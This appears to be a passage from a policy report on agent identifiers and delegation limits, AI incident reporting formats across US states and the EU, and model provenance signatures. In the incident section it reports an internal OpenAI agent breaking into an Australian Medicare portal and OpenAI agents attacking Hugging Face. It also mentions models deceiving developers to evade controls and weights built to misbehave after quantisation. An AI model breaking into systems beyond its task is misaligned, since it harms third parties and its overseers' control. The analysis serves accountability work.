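The permission that accompanies an agent's identifier, rather than the identifier itself, has to limit what the agent may spend. This becomes difficult when one agent passes its permission to another. The draft standard *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends that each delegation be able only to narrow authority. It explains that with many existing tokens, only the issuer's own policy keeps a later agent from receiving more authority than an earlier one had, and an outsider cannot verify that the issuer followed that policy.

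Suppose Maya's agent allows the sub-agent $350 of her $500 for the flight. If the bank receives this limit with the payment request, it can refuse to pay $1,300. But narrowing each permission does not limit the total. The agent could start a second sub-agent to book a hotel and allow it $350 too, so that together they could spend $700. To prevent this, the bank must keep a running total for Maya's original permission, so both sub-agents need to present a reference to that permission.

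OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens can record the whole chain of agents, with the current agent first and earlier ones nested behind it. A service that follows the standard considers the current agent but not the earlier ones when it decides whether to grant access. The chain is therefore mainly useful afterwards, in disputes over who was at fault.

Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture for disputes over which agent made a mistake. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled and has no way to tell which agent was at fault. They propose that each party record its own part and that all the records share a trace identifier. The records would cover conversations with the user, actions, delegations and changes in permission.

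Three records might be enough to settle Maya's case: her instruction to spend no more than $500, the delegation to the sub-agent, and the airline's record of the purchase. If the delegation set a limit of $350, the sub-agent exceeded its authority, but if the limit was $1,500, the first agent is at fault. The airline records the request it received, so TripCo cannot alter that evidence by editing its own logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want someone other than the agent's operator to keep the agent's records, because an agent's record of itself is poor evidence for an outsider.

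According to the proposal itself, the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It also depends on every step passing the identifiers along. In a reply to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one or more steps use cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) or API keys (fixed codes that programs use for access). If the sub-agent logs in to the airline's website with Maya's password, the airline's records will show that Maya bought the ticket herself.

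### Agents that present no identifier

NIST reports that people often give agents their personal and work passwords, and that consumer services may then struggle to tell an agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on agent credentials that can be linked to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

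The analogy with the LEI fails here. A bank can tell when a corporate client has no LEI, and every such client is supposed to have one. But it cannot refuse an unlabelled agent that looks like a human customer, and a fraudster would choose to look like one. An identifier requirement therefore helps honest agents prove who is responsible for them more than it exposes dishonest ones.

Chan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents that identify themselves rather than blocking those that don't. A service could limit how fast unlabelled agents may send requests, or let labelled ones skip the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The service would still have to detect automation, but developers would have a reason to add labels voluntarily. A legal duty to label agents could reinforce these measures for companies that sell them, since a regulator can buy and test their products.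 It would have little effect on someone who runs a model at home and gives it a password.

### Standards and law in late 2026

NIST has treated the contents of an agent identifier as an open question. In February 2026, its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) asked what metadata is essential, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Replying to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, an OpenID Foundation group (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed answers that agents and their users expect from identity systems and the systems that organisations have installed.

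The August post's partial answer was that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system operating them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The project is supposed to end in a non-binding practice guide for organisations. Its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although a future phase could include public-facing agents. To the airline, TripCo's sub-agent is an external agent from an untrusted source, so the first phase does not cover the case where a shared identifier is most useful.

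At the IETF, progress has been slower. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a session to form a working group on linking what users intend, what they permit and what agents do. The plan was to reuse OAuth, WIMSE and other existing standards, extend HTTP, and add a new data model for the records. The request was marked as declined on 6 July. The subject returned in November at IETF 127, in a preliminary session that could not act as a working group. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz remains an individual draft with no formal standing.

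Proposals for agent identity and permissions compete or overlap. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares a WIMSE draft on AI identity with two independent proposals for agent permissions, both called AAuth. A law that imposed one complete format now would repeat GOSIP's mistake of choosing a design before people had used it widely. The components are much more mature than the plans for combining them, so a law could more safely specify what an agent must be able to prove.

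Existing law addresses different questions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which one. The Act's rules for high-risk systems provide for a public register with a reference for each system. Even if TripCo's program counted as high-risk, its reference would cover every copy of the program and would not distinguish Maya's booking from anyone else's. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents.

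### The same label at every service

A permanent label would also let companies track a person across services. Flanagan gives examples of people who use agents to manage a medical condition, look for affordable housing or find new work without telling their current clients. If every service sees the same label, they can combine their records. Those records may reveal more than a browsing history, because an agent's instructions can include the person's reasons and limits. For example, an airline learns much more from an agent that asks for a flight suited to a certain illness and early enough for a job interview than it does from a visit to its website.

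One solution is to give the agent a different label at each service. The airline sees one label, a pharmacy sees another, and only TripCo knows that they belong to the same instance. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest such labels where services don't need to match their records. The agent must also use a different key for each service, because a shared public key would link the labels. Separate labels make fraud harder to detect. If an agent cheats both the airline and a hotel, their complaints will carry different labels, and an investigator will have to ask TripCo to match them.

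Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one attribute without revealing the others. The issuer combines each attribute with a random number, calculates a hash (a short code that changes if the input does) from the two, and signs the list of hashes. To prove an attribute, the agent reveals it with its random number, and the service recalculates the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. However, the issuer's signature is the same each time the agent shows the credential, so services could use it to match their records. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials.

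Delegation records raise the same problem. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a chain passed from one organisation to another can reveal who took part earlier, how large the task was and how it was organised. They suggest encrypting chain identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or replacing the chain with an opaque code when it leaves the organisation.

None of these methods hides Maya if she is the issuer's only customer. If she runs an agent at home and issues its credentials under her own web address, the issuer's name identifies her. To stay anonymous, she needs an issuer with many other customers.

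### The shortest sufficient list

Under Beck's rule of minimal sufficiency, designers must identify the necessary uses of an agent identifier before choosing its fields. A reasonable list has five uses: matching a service's records of the same instance, reaching the accountable party, detecting a copied label, rejecting an agent that its operator has withdrawn, and tracing a sub-agent back to the instruction that started it. Four fields, signed together by the issuer, would serve the first four uses.

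| Field | What it enables | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Instance label, which may differ between services | Matching a service's records of one instance | Developers who run many tasks under one shared account |
| Issuer's name | Reaching the accountable party, if necessary through the issuer | People who run their own agents and have nobody to vouch for them |
| Public key | Detecting a copied label | Agents that rely on a user's password, cookies or a fixed API key |
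| Expiry time | Rejecting a withdrawn agent soon after its operator stops renewing the credential | Agents that lose contact with their issuer for longer than the credential lasts |

The fifth use does not require another visible field. Each issuer could keep a private record of the accountable party, the software and model version, and the label of whoever started the instance. An investigator could follow the chain from one issuer to the next. Agents would have to show less, and Maya would be better protected than if the airline could see the chain. But the chain would break if one issuer went out of business or destroyed its records. For agents that can spend large sums, lawmakers might reasonably require each request to include an encrypted copy of the chain.

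Removing the fields one at a time tests whether the list is minimal. Without the issuer's name, the airline doesn't know whose signature to check or whom to contact. Without the public key, anyone can reuse a copied credential until it expires. The expiry time could be dropped if every service checked a status list, but many probably wouldn't. The separate label is the hardest field to justify, because a public key is already unique and could serve as the label for an agent that never changes its key. A separate label is needed only if agents have to change keys while they are running, which is likely for those that work for weeks.

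The spending limit belongs to the permission, which can change from one task to the next, so it is not on the list. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity technology, proposed a fuller identifier in its comments to NIST, one that would tie each agent to its owning organisation, operating context, authorised capabilities and a delegation chain that ends with a responsible legal person. But SpruceID also recommends a lasting identity and temporary capabilities, which is a good reason to keep the two in separate documents.

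Model versions and safety certificates are harder to leave out. Chan and colleagues want people to be able to avoid systems that are unusually vulnerable to attack, but with only the four fields, the airline could not do this before selling the seat. Lawmakers who consider this use necessary would have to add a field, and every developer would then have to disclose which system its agents run on. An optional attribute seems sufficient until there are certificates that services widely trust.

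Requiring an issuer's name is likely to exclude the most people who have done nothing wrong. Let's Encrypt can issue website certificates automatically because it only checks that the applicant controls a web address. An issuer of agent credentials must be able to reach a person or a company, and checking identities costs money. The issuer may also be tempted to vouch for customers it has not checked, as some telephone companies have done with signed calls. A cheaper option for low-risk agents is to accept a verified email address, which is enough to deliver a warning about a malfunction but would not reliably identify someone intending fraud.

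## Could one incident format serve every regulator?

One format could carry the basic facts of an AI incident to every regulator, because what happened, when and to whom is the same for all of them. Regulators disagree much more about which events a developer must report and how soon. A shared format cannot settle those questions, but regulators could use one without agreeing on them.

### Definition, duty and format

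A reporting rule has three parts that people often merge. The definition determines which events count as incidents. The duty specifies who must report them, to whom and by when. The format determines how the report presents the facts.

Only the format is a narrow waist in the strict sense, since developers write to it and readers read from it. If California allows 15 days for a report and New York allows three, a developer can send both states the same file on different days. But if the states require different facts, or the same facts in incompatible forms, the developer needs two files even when the deadlines match.

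Treating a law's definitions and duties as one thing can make the law look both harmonised and divergent. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the change as closer alignment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, acknowledges that some key definitions now match but calls other provisions, including the deadline for reporting incidents, a marked departure. Both accounts are right, because New York brought the definition into line with California's without doing the same for the reporting duty.

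### What five duties require

Three US states have passed laws on incidents involving frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes two more duties, one for the most capable general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
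|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | Date; why the incident qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | The same four items |
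| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | The same four items |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
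| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law) | The same "serious incident", once a causal link is at least reasonably likely | At most 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | No list in the Act itself |

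The EU's high-risk rules were due in 2026 and 2027, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. The Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which dates from May. The Illinois Senate Democrats give the same deadlines and recipients for the signed law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items. In a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the Illinois duty to report incidents starts at the beginning of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as starting it a year later.

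The states' four triggers are so narrow that an agent that misdirects a few thousand payments would meet none of them. Two require a death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning certain kinds of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

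The deadlines differ in when they start as well as how long they are. Suppose a developer has enough evidence for a reasonable belief on 1 March and finishes investigating on 11 March. Illinois would expect a report by 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The reporting section that Counsel Stack reproduces does not define that word, so the deadline could be 16 March or 26 March. A shared record can work for all of these rules if it has separate fields for when the incident happened, when the developer first suspected it and when the developer confirmed it. Each regulator can then calculate its own deadline.

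#### How close the states are to a common format

The states' four items are the closest thing in law to a common AI incident record, but they specify only what a report must cover. None of the three laws prescribes how to write a date or name a model, and most of the information would be in free text. The New York law, as published by the State Senate, calls for disclosures that are "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The Illinois amendment required developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, but did not require that format for incident reports.

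One of the four items also requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, an answer that is meaningful only under that law's definition. The other three items could go to any regulator. A shared format should therefore keep the facts together and put legal claims in a separate attachment for each law.

All three states also allow a developer to comply with a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. California and New York may designate a rule whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to theirs. The Illinois amendment added the condition that the federal rule require independent audits. A federal rule without an audit requirement could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, even if every incident form were identical.

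The reports may have fewer readers than the hourglass model implies. In all three states, they are exempt from public-records laws. California can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but its law does not mention insurers, researchers or foreign governments. These outsiders will see only anonymised totals, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A shared format saves little work if the records cannot be shared, so part of its value depends on confidentiality rules.

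### Seven required answers and twenty-two optional ones

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a broader record in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The record has 29 criteria, 7 mandatory and 22 optional, which include the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data and the model. The framework is not binding and sets no deadline, so "mandatory" means only that a record is incomplete without the answer.

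This small core with optional extensions resembles POSIX and has a similar weakness, which is that the burden on developers would depend on how many optional criteria regulators made compulsory. If two regulators each required five, with no overlap, a developer reporting to both would have to supply 17 answers instead of 7. The framework would still help, because both regulators would mean the same thing by each criterion.

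A list of criteria also needs a file format before software can use it. One developer might describe the severity of an incident as "high" and another as "3". The AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit project, stores each of its reports as JSON, a text format that pairs every value with a label. The labels cover the developer, the organisation using the system, the affected system, the type of problem, the description and the date. A program can check that a report has a valid date, but not that the date is true. *Standardised Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposed a schema with added fields for severity, cause and harm. Investigators would find these more useful than a date, but people are more likely to disagree about them.

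### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows what a minimal record would have held and what it would have left out. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of this from an email in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. A minimal record might look like this:

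| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | Assigned by the first organisation to receive the record |
| System | Internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models; agent identifier, if it had one |
| Happened | 19 June 2026, about 4 to 5 a.m., UTC+10 |
| Noticed by developer | By 12 August 2026 |
| Affected organisation | Services Australia |
| Description | Agent made the portal's server run instructions without an account or password, read program files and settings, and created a test file |
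| Known harm | Access to non-public files; no evidence of access to personal records |
| Related records | Possible incidents at other Australian government systems |
| Contact | OpenAI's security team |

Sources can disagree even on the date of an incident. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the breach happened on 18 July. The tabled documents and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) both put it in June. When it was 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, it was still 18 June in San Francisco, so "18 July" may be a mistake for 18 June, the American date. A date field with a time zone would prevent such confusion.

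#### What each set of rules would add

The comparison below illustrates the forms and does not show that any of these laws applied to the breach. The breach took place in Australia, before the New York and Illinois duties and the EU's duty for high-risk systems had taken effect.

- **The three states** would add whether the incident involved internal use, which it did by OpenAI's account, and why it qualified. The second answer would be difficult. Nobody was hurt, the Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) report quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor", and the public accounts describe an intrusion into someone else's server rather than deception of OpenAI.
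- **The EU's duty for general-purpose models** would add possible corrective measures. The code of practice also covers the chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response and the root cause. It allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.
- **The EU's duty for high-risk systems** would add an established or reasonably likely causal link, and would require the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The report would go to the authority in the member state where the incident happened, and here there was none.

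If the clocks had started on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, a five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, so any of these deadlines would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks. But 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Only better monitoring would shorten that period, because a reporting deadline takes effect after it.

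None of the five duties requires anyone to notify the victim, so Services Australia might not have been told even under full compliance. OpenAI did email the agency, but at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after it was sent. The New York law will require large developers to give the state three named contacts. To reach victims, developers would need a similar directory of contacts at the organisations their agents might harm, or a public body that forwards reports.

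On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing incidents. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This is an improvement since November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any such framework at OpenAI. However, complex cases involving third parties are allowed more time. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of them, although cases with an outside victim are arguably the most urgent to disclose.

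### What a bare number can do

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three government systems besides Medicare were potentially compromised. One regulator might count this as a single incident with four victims and another as four incidents, so a database that merged their totals would be wrong. Software security had a similar problem in the 1990s, when each maker of security tools had its own names for the same flaws and customers could not tell whether two tools had found the same flaw.

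The solution was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the non-profit organisation MITRE launched in 1999. Each publicly known flaw gets a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in the logging program Log4j. The number contains the year and a serial number, but no information about how dangerous the flaw is. The flaw's short public record contains little more than the affected product, a description and references. Hundreds of software makers and other organisations can assign numbers, following rules that generally require separate numbers for flaws that can be fixed independently.

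Other organisations supply the remaining information. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds scores and product details, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to be using. None needs the others' permission, because they all use the same identifying number for each flaw. An AI incident number could similarly let an insurer, a regulator and a researcher add their own assessments of the Medicare breach without first agreeing on how serious it was.

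Keeping these functions separate also limits the damage when one of them fails. In early 2024 the National Vulnerability Database fell far behind and thousands of new flaws had no official score, but organisations kept assigning CVE numbers. The numbering is more vulnerable because one government pays for it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its US contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it for eleven months at the last moment. Incident numbers would be cheap to issue, but many services that depend on them would stop working properly if the funding ended.

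The software flaws that CVE catalogs are easier to verify than AI incidents. A flaw stays in a program until someone fixes it, so a second researcher can usually confirm it. An AI agent may behave differently when someone repeats the same task, and the only evidence of what it did the first time may be in the developer's logs.

### Disagreement about the same event

One reason to leave severity out of the core record is that people rate it inconsistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. CVSS is an established system with written instructions, so different people applying a new scale to AI incidents would probably do no better at first.

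Accounts of the Medicare breach differ on its cause. OpenAI's email to Services Australia presented it as a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, which suggests that the fault lay in the portal. Later that month the company called it a new kind of cyber incident and apologised for its models' behaviour. The deputy prime minister blamed "misaligned behavior", meaning that the agent pursued its task in a way nobody intended, but also conceded that the information was not behind "a particularly high fence". A drop-down menu that allowed only one cause would force the reporter to choose between these explanations before anyone had investigated. A record could instead describe the actions and leave the cause to a later, signed assessment, without losing any facts.

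Reporters would still have to decide whether an event was an incident at all. A shared format would let two regulators see that they had classified the same facts differently, but it would not resolve the disagreement.

### The reports that nobody files

A format also has no effect on incidents that go unreported. Some of the best evidence on how many these might be comes from medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reported side effects with the number found by other means. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Most of the reporting schemes relied on busy doctors, whose incentives differ from those of AI companies, so the figure should not be applied directly to AI. But most side effects went unreported even though the schemes had reporting forms and offices to receive them.

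Some AI incidents go unreported because the developer does not know about them. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, and *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch several weeks later. This is a reason to let victims file records as well as developers. The states allow this, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a portal open to the public. It is also much harder for either party to distort the record of an event when both write their own accounts independently.

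An incident report can follow the required format and still omit the most important fact. US regulators require companies that operate automated cars to report certain crashes. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report described the collision but left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its crash reports in 2024, and a further $500,000 after admitting that it had filed a false report. A conformance test would not have caught the omission, which was revealed by the company's own video.

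### What aviation does beyond the form

Aviation safety reporting is a common model for AI, but the reporting form is its least important part. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

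The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

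The state AI laws keep reports confidential, but their reporting sections contain no equivalent of the FAA's waiver. In Illinois, one of the two recipients is the attorney general, who also enforces the law, so a developer that reports a borderline case is giving evidence to a possible opponent in court. Lawmakers may reasonably refuse to excuse a large company as readily as an individual pilot, but then they should expect companies to report mostly what they could not have hidden. Companies could report near misses, from which aviation has learned a great deal, through a separate channel to a body with no enforcement powers.

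Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The agreement also leaves out everyone else, much as United's warning did.

After a serious aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, can examine the wreckage and read the flight recorders instead of relying on the airline's account. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such investigations is prevention, not to assign blame. Australian officials had no comparable access after the Medicare breach. They depended on OpenAI's account, as the inspectors who read Volkswagen's diagnostic port depended on Volkswagen's. The minister responsible for government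 services said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing, nearly two weeks after its email.

### A warning from CIRCIA

US cybersecurity law shows how long the definitions can take. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The act sets these deadlines but leaves CISA to decide which companies and incidents are covered.

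CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would have applied to more than 316,000 organisations. It defined a substantial incident partly by a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and a "serious" impact on safety, with no numerical thresholds. Companies complained that the rule covered too many organisations and too many minor events, and that it duplicated reports they already had to make. The final rule was due in October 2025, but CISA postponed it into 2026 to reconsider the scope and the burden. As a result, the 72-hour reporting deadline set by Congress was still not binding more than three years later.

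Federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents duplicated one another. A 2023 Department of Homeland Security report on harmonising them counted 45 already in force, run by 22 agencies. It recommended a model definition, timeline and form. The form is the easiest of the three to adopt, because an agency can accept it without changing its definition of an incident. But by then each agency had its own form, and companies had built their procedures around those forms.

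AI regulators are at an earlier stage. California's portal is open, New York and Illinois have reason to finish theirs by January 2027, and the European Commission published separate templates for its two reporting duties in late 2025. If these bodies agreed now on a record number, the separate dates, the names of the system and the affected organisation, and a plain description, they could keep debating triggers and deadlines for years without making developers rewrite their software. If lawmakers waited for a common definition of an AI incident before setting a shared format, developers could face a different form for each regulator.

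## What can model provenance metadata prove?

When an incident record names a faulty model, investigators will want to find every product built from it. Provenance metadata could lead them to those products if it is accurate. A digital signature can prove that a model's files have not changed since a particular party signed them, but not how that party made the model, which outsiders can rarely work out from the files alone.

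Model metadata records a model's developer, version and component files, along with the earlier models and data used to make it. Output metadata identifies the system that produced a particular image, recording or text. Tracing a faulty model requires model metadata, but governments have mostly legislated on output metadata, so much of the evidence on how a provenance mandate works in practice comes from output labels.

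### What a signature covers

A model file's hash, a short code calculated from the file, changes if anyone alters even a single weight. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. To make such a replacement detectable, the publisher signs the hash with a private key.

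A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, its settings and the vocabulary it uses to split up text. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing them together. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. IBM signs some of its Granite models this way. To check one, a user must specify the IBM identity that should have signed it, and the check fails if any file in the folder has been added or altered.

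OMS lets publishers sign a model with a certificate from a recognised authority, a certificate they issued to themselves, or a bare key with no name attached. A bare key can show that the same person signed this month's model and last month's, but not who that person is. A law that required only "a signature" would therefore allow signatures that can't be traced to an accountable party.

### From release to the hospital

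Suppose a hospital wants software that summarises patients' letters on its own computers. A company called Northlake releases a general language model and signs it. ClinicSoft fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on medical letters. A volunteer then quantises ClinicSoft's version, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Another volunteer merges ClinicSoft's version with a model that is better at French, averaging the two models' weights.

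| Step | What a signature proves afterwards | What supports the link to the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Northlake signed exactly these files | No earlier model |
| Fine-tuning | ClinicSoft signed the new files | ClinicSoft's statement, and perhaps a test of the model's behaviour |
| Quantisation | The volunteer signed the smaller file | Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes |
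| Merging | The second volunteer signed the result | Repeating the arithmetic, if the volunteer published the exact recipe |

Northlake's signature stops matching as soon as anyone changes the weights, because changed weights have different hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning, quantising or pruning a model (removing some of its weights) means hashing and signing it again, which is slow for models that exceed a terabyte. Some fine-tuning methods, however, leave the original weights alone and put all the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. If ClinicSoft distributes its work this way, the hospital can still check Northlake's signature on the original files.

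### Repeating the quantisation

Quantisation ought to be the easiest link to verify, since it is a calculation on a known file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tested this on the 200 most-downloaded repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Two contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 disclosed everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting an identical file. The original weights and any calibration data were in principle available for 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of the conditions in which the publisher's conversion software had been built.

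These details affect the weights themselves. The software runs a small optimisation to choose a scale for each block of weights, which sets how coarsely the block is rounded. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is selected, and the resulting files then differ even though both conversions were done honestly.

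Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the information on the model's page, they reproduced one. After they added two missing facts, the compiler's rounding setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another. The remaining file came from an older version of the software that also depended on the processor's instruction set.

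They could not recreate the calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. For one model they had the same text and software version, yet none of their 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but it changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantised model. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and include its hash.

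Most of this is easy to fix. One compiler setting made the tested conversions match across both processor types, except for some blocks of zeros in an older version. It had no statistically detectable effect on quality in the one model measured. The Debian operating system is an encouraging precedent, since a decade of work has made more than 96% of its packages reproducible in continuous tests. The most popular GGUF repositories also belong to only 61 publishers, so changing a few publishers' habits, or the software's defaults, would help a lot.

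Liu and Tsai explain that only the recalculation links the quantised file to ClinicSoft's weights. A signature from the volunteer would not be enough, because somebody who has secretly altered the file can sign it just as validly. Even an exact recalculation can reproduce an attack, because an attacker can design weights that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave once someone quantises them.

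### Bills of materials and model cards

OMS covers the integrity of files but not yet their history. It reserves space for more fields, and its developers plan to add training data sources, model versions and hardware. Other formats already record this information but provide much weaker evidence that it is accurate.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX, the main formats for software, have both been extended to AI and can record a model's developer, version, licence, parent models and datasets. Sharif objects that the two formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification, and in an individual IETF draft has proposed a chain of signed evidence from training data to output. A developer can sign a bill of materials, but the signature only proves who wrote it.

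SPDX and CycloneDX hold much of the same information but arrange it differently, so a tool built for one needs an adapter to read the other. A law could avoid choosing between them by specifying a few facts that both must be able to express.

Model cards are documents that describe, mostly in prose, what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. They are more useful than a list of hashes to a doctor deciding whether to trust a model, but software cannot reliably extract a model's parent or version from free text.

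### What developers disclose

Hugging Face hosts millions of models and leaves most documentation to whoever uploads them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The bills scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69.

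Every bill of materials had all the required fields, but this is weak evidence about the models. The required fields include the CycloneDX version and the bill's own serial number, which the tool can supply for any model. On average, the bills covered only 20% of model-card information. Licences appeared in 73% of the bills and datasets in 39%, while only 211 bills had a meaningful description of the model. A mandate that measured compliance by required fields could also give perfect scores to useless records.

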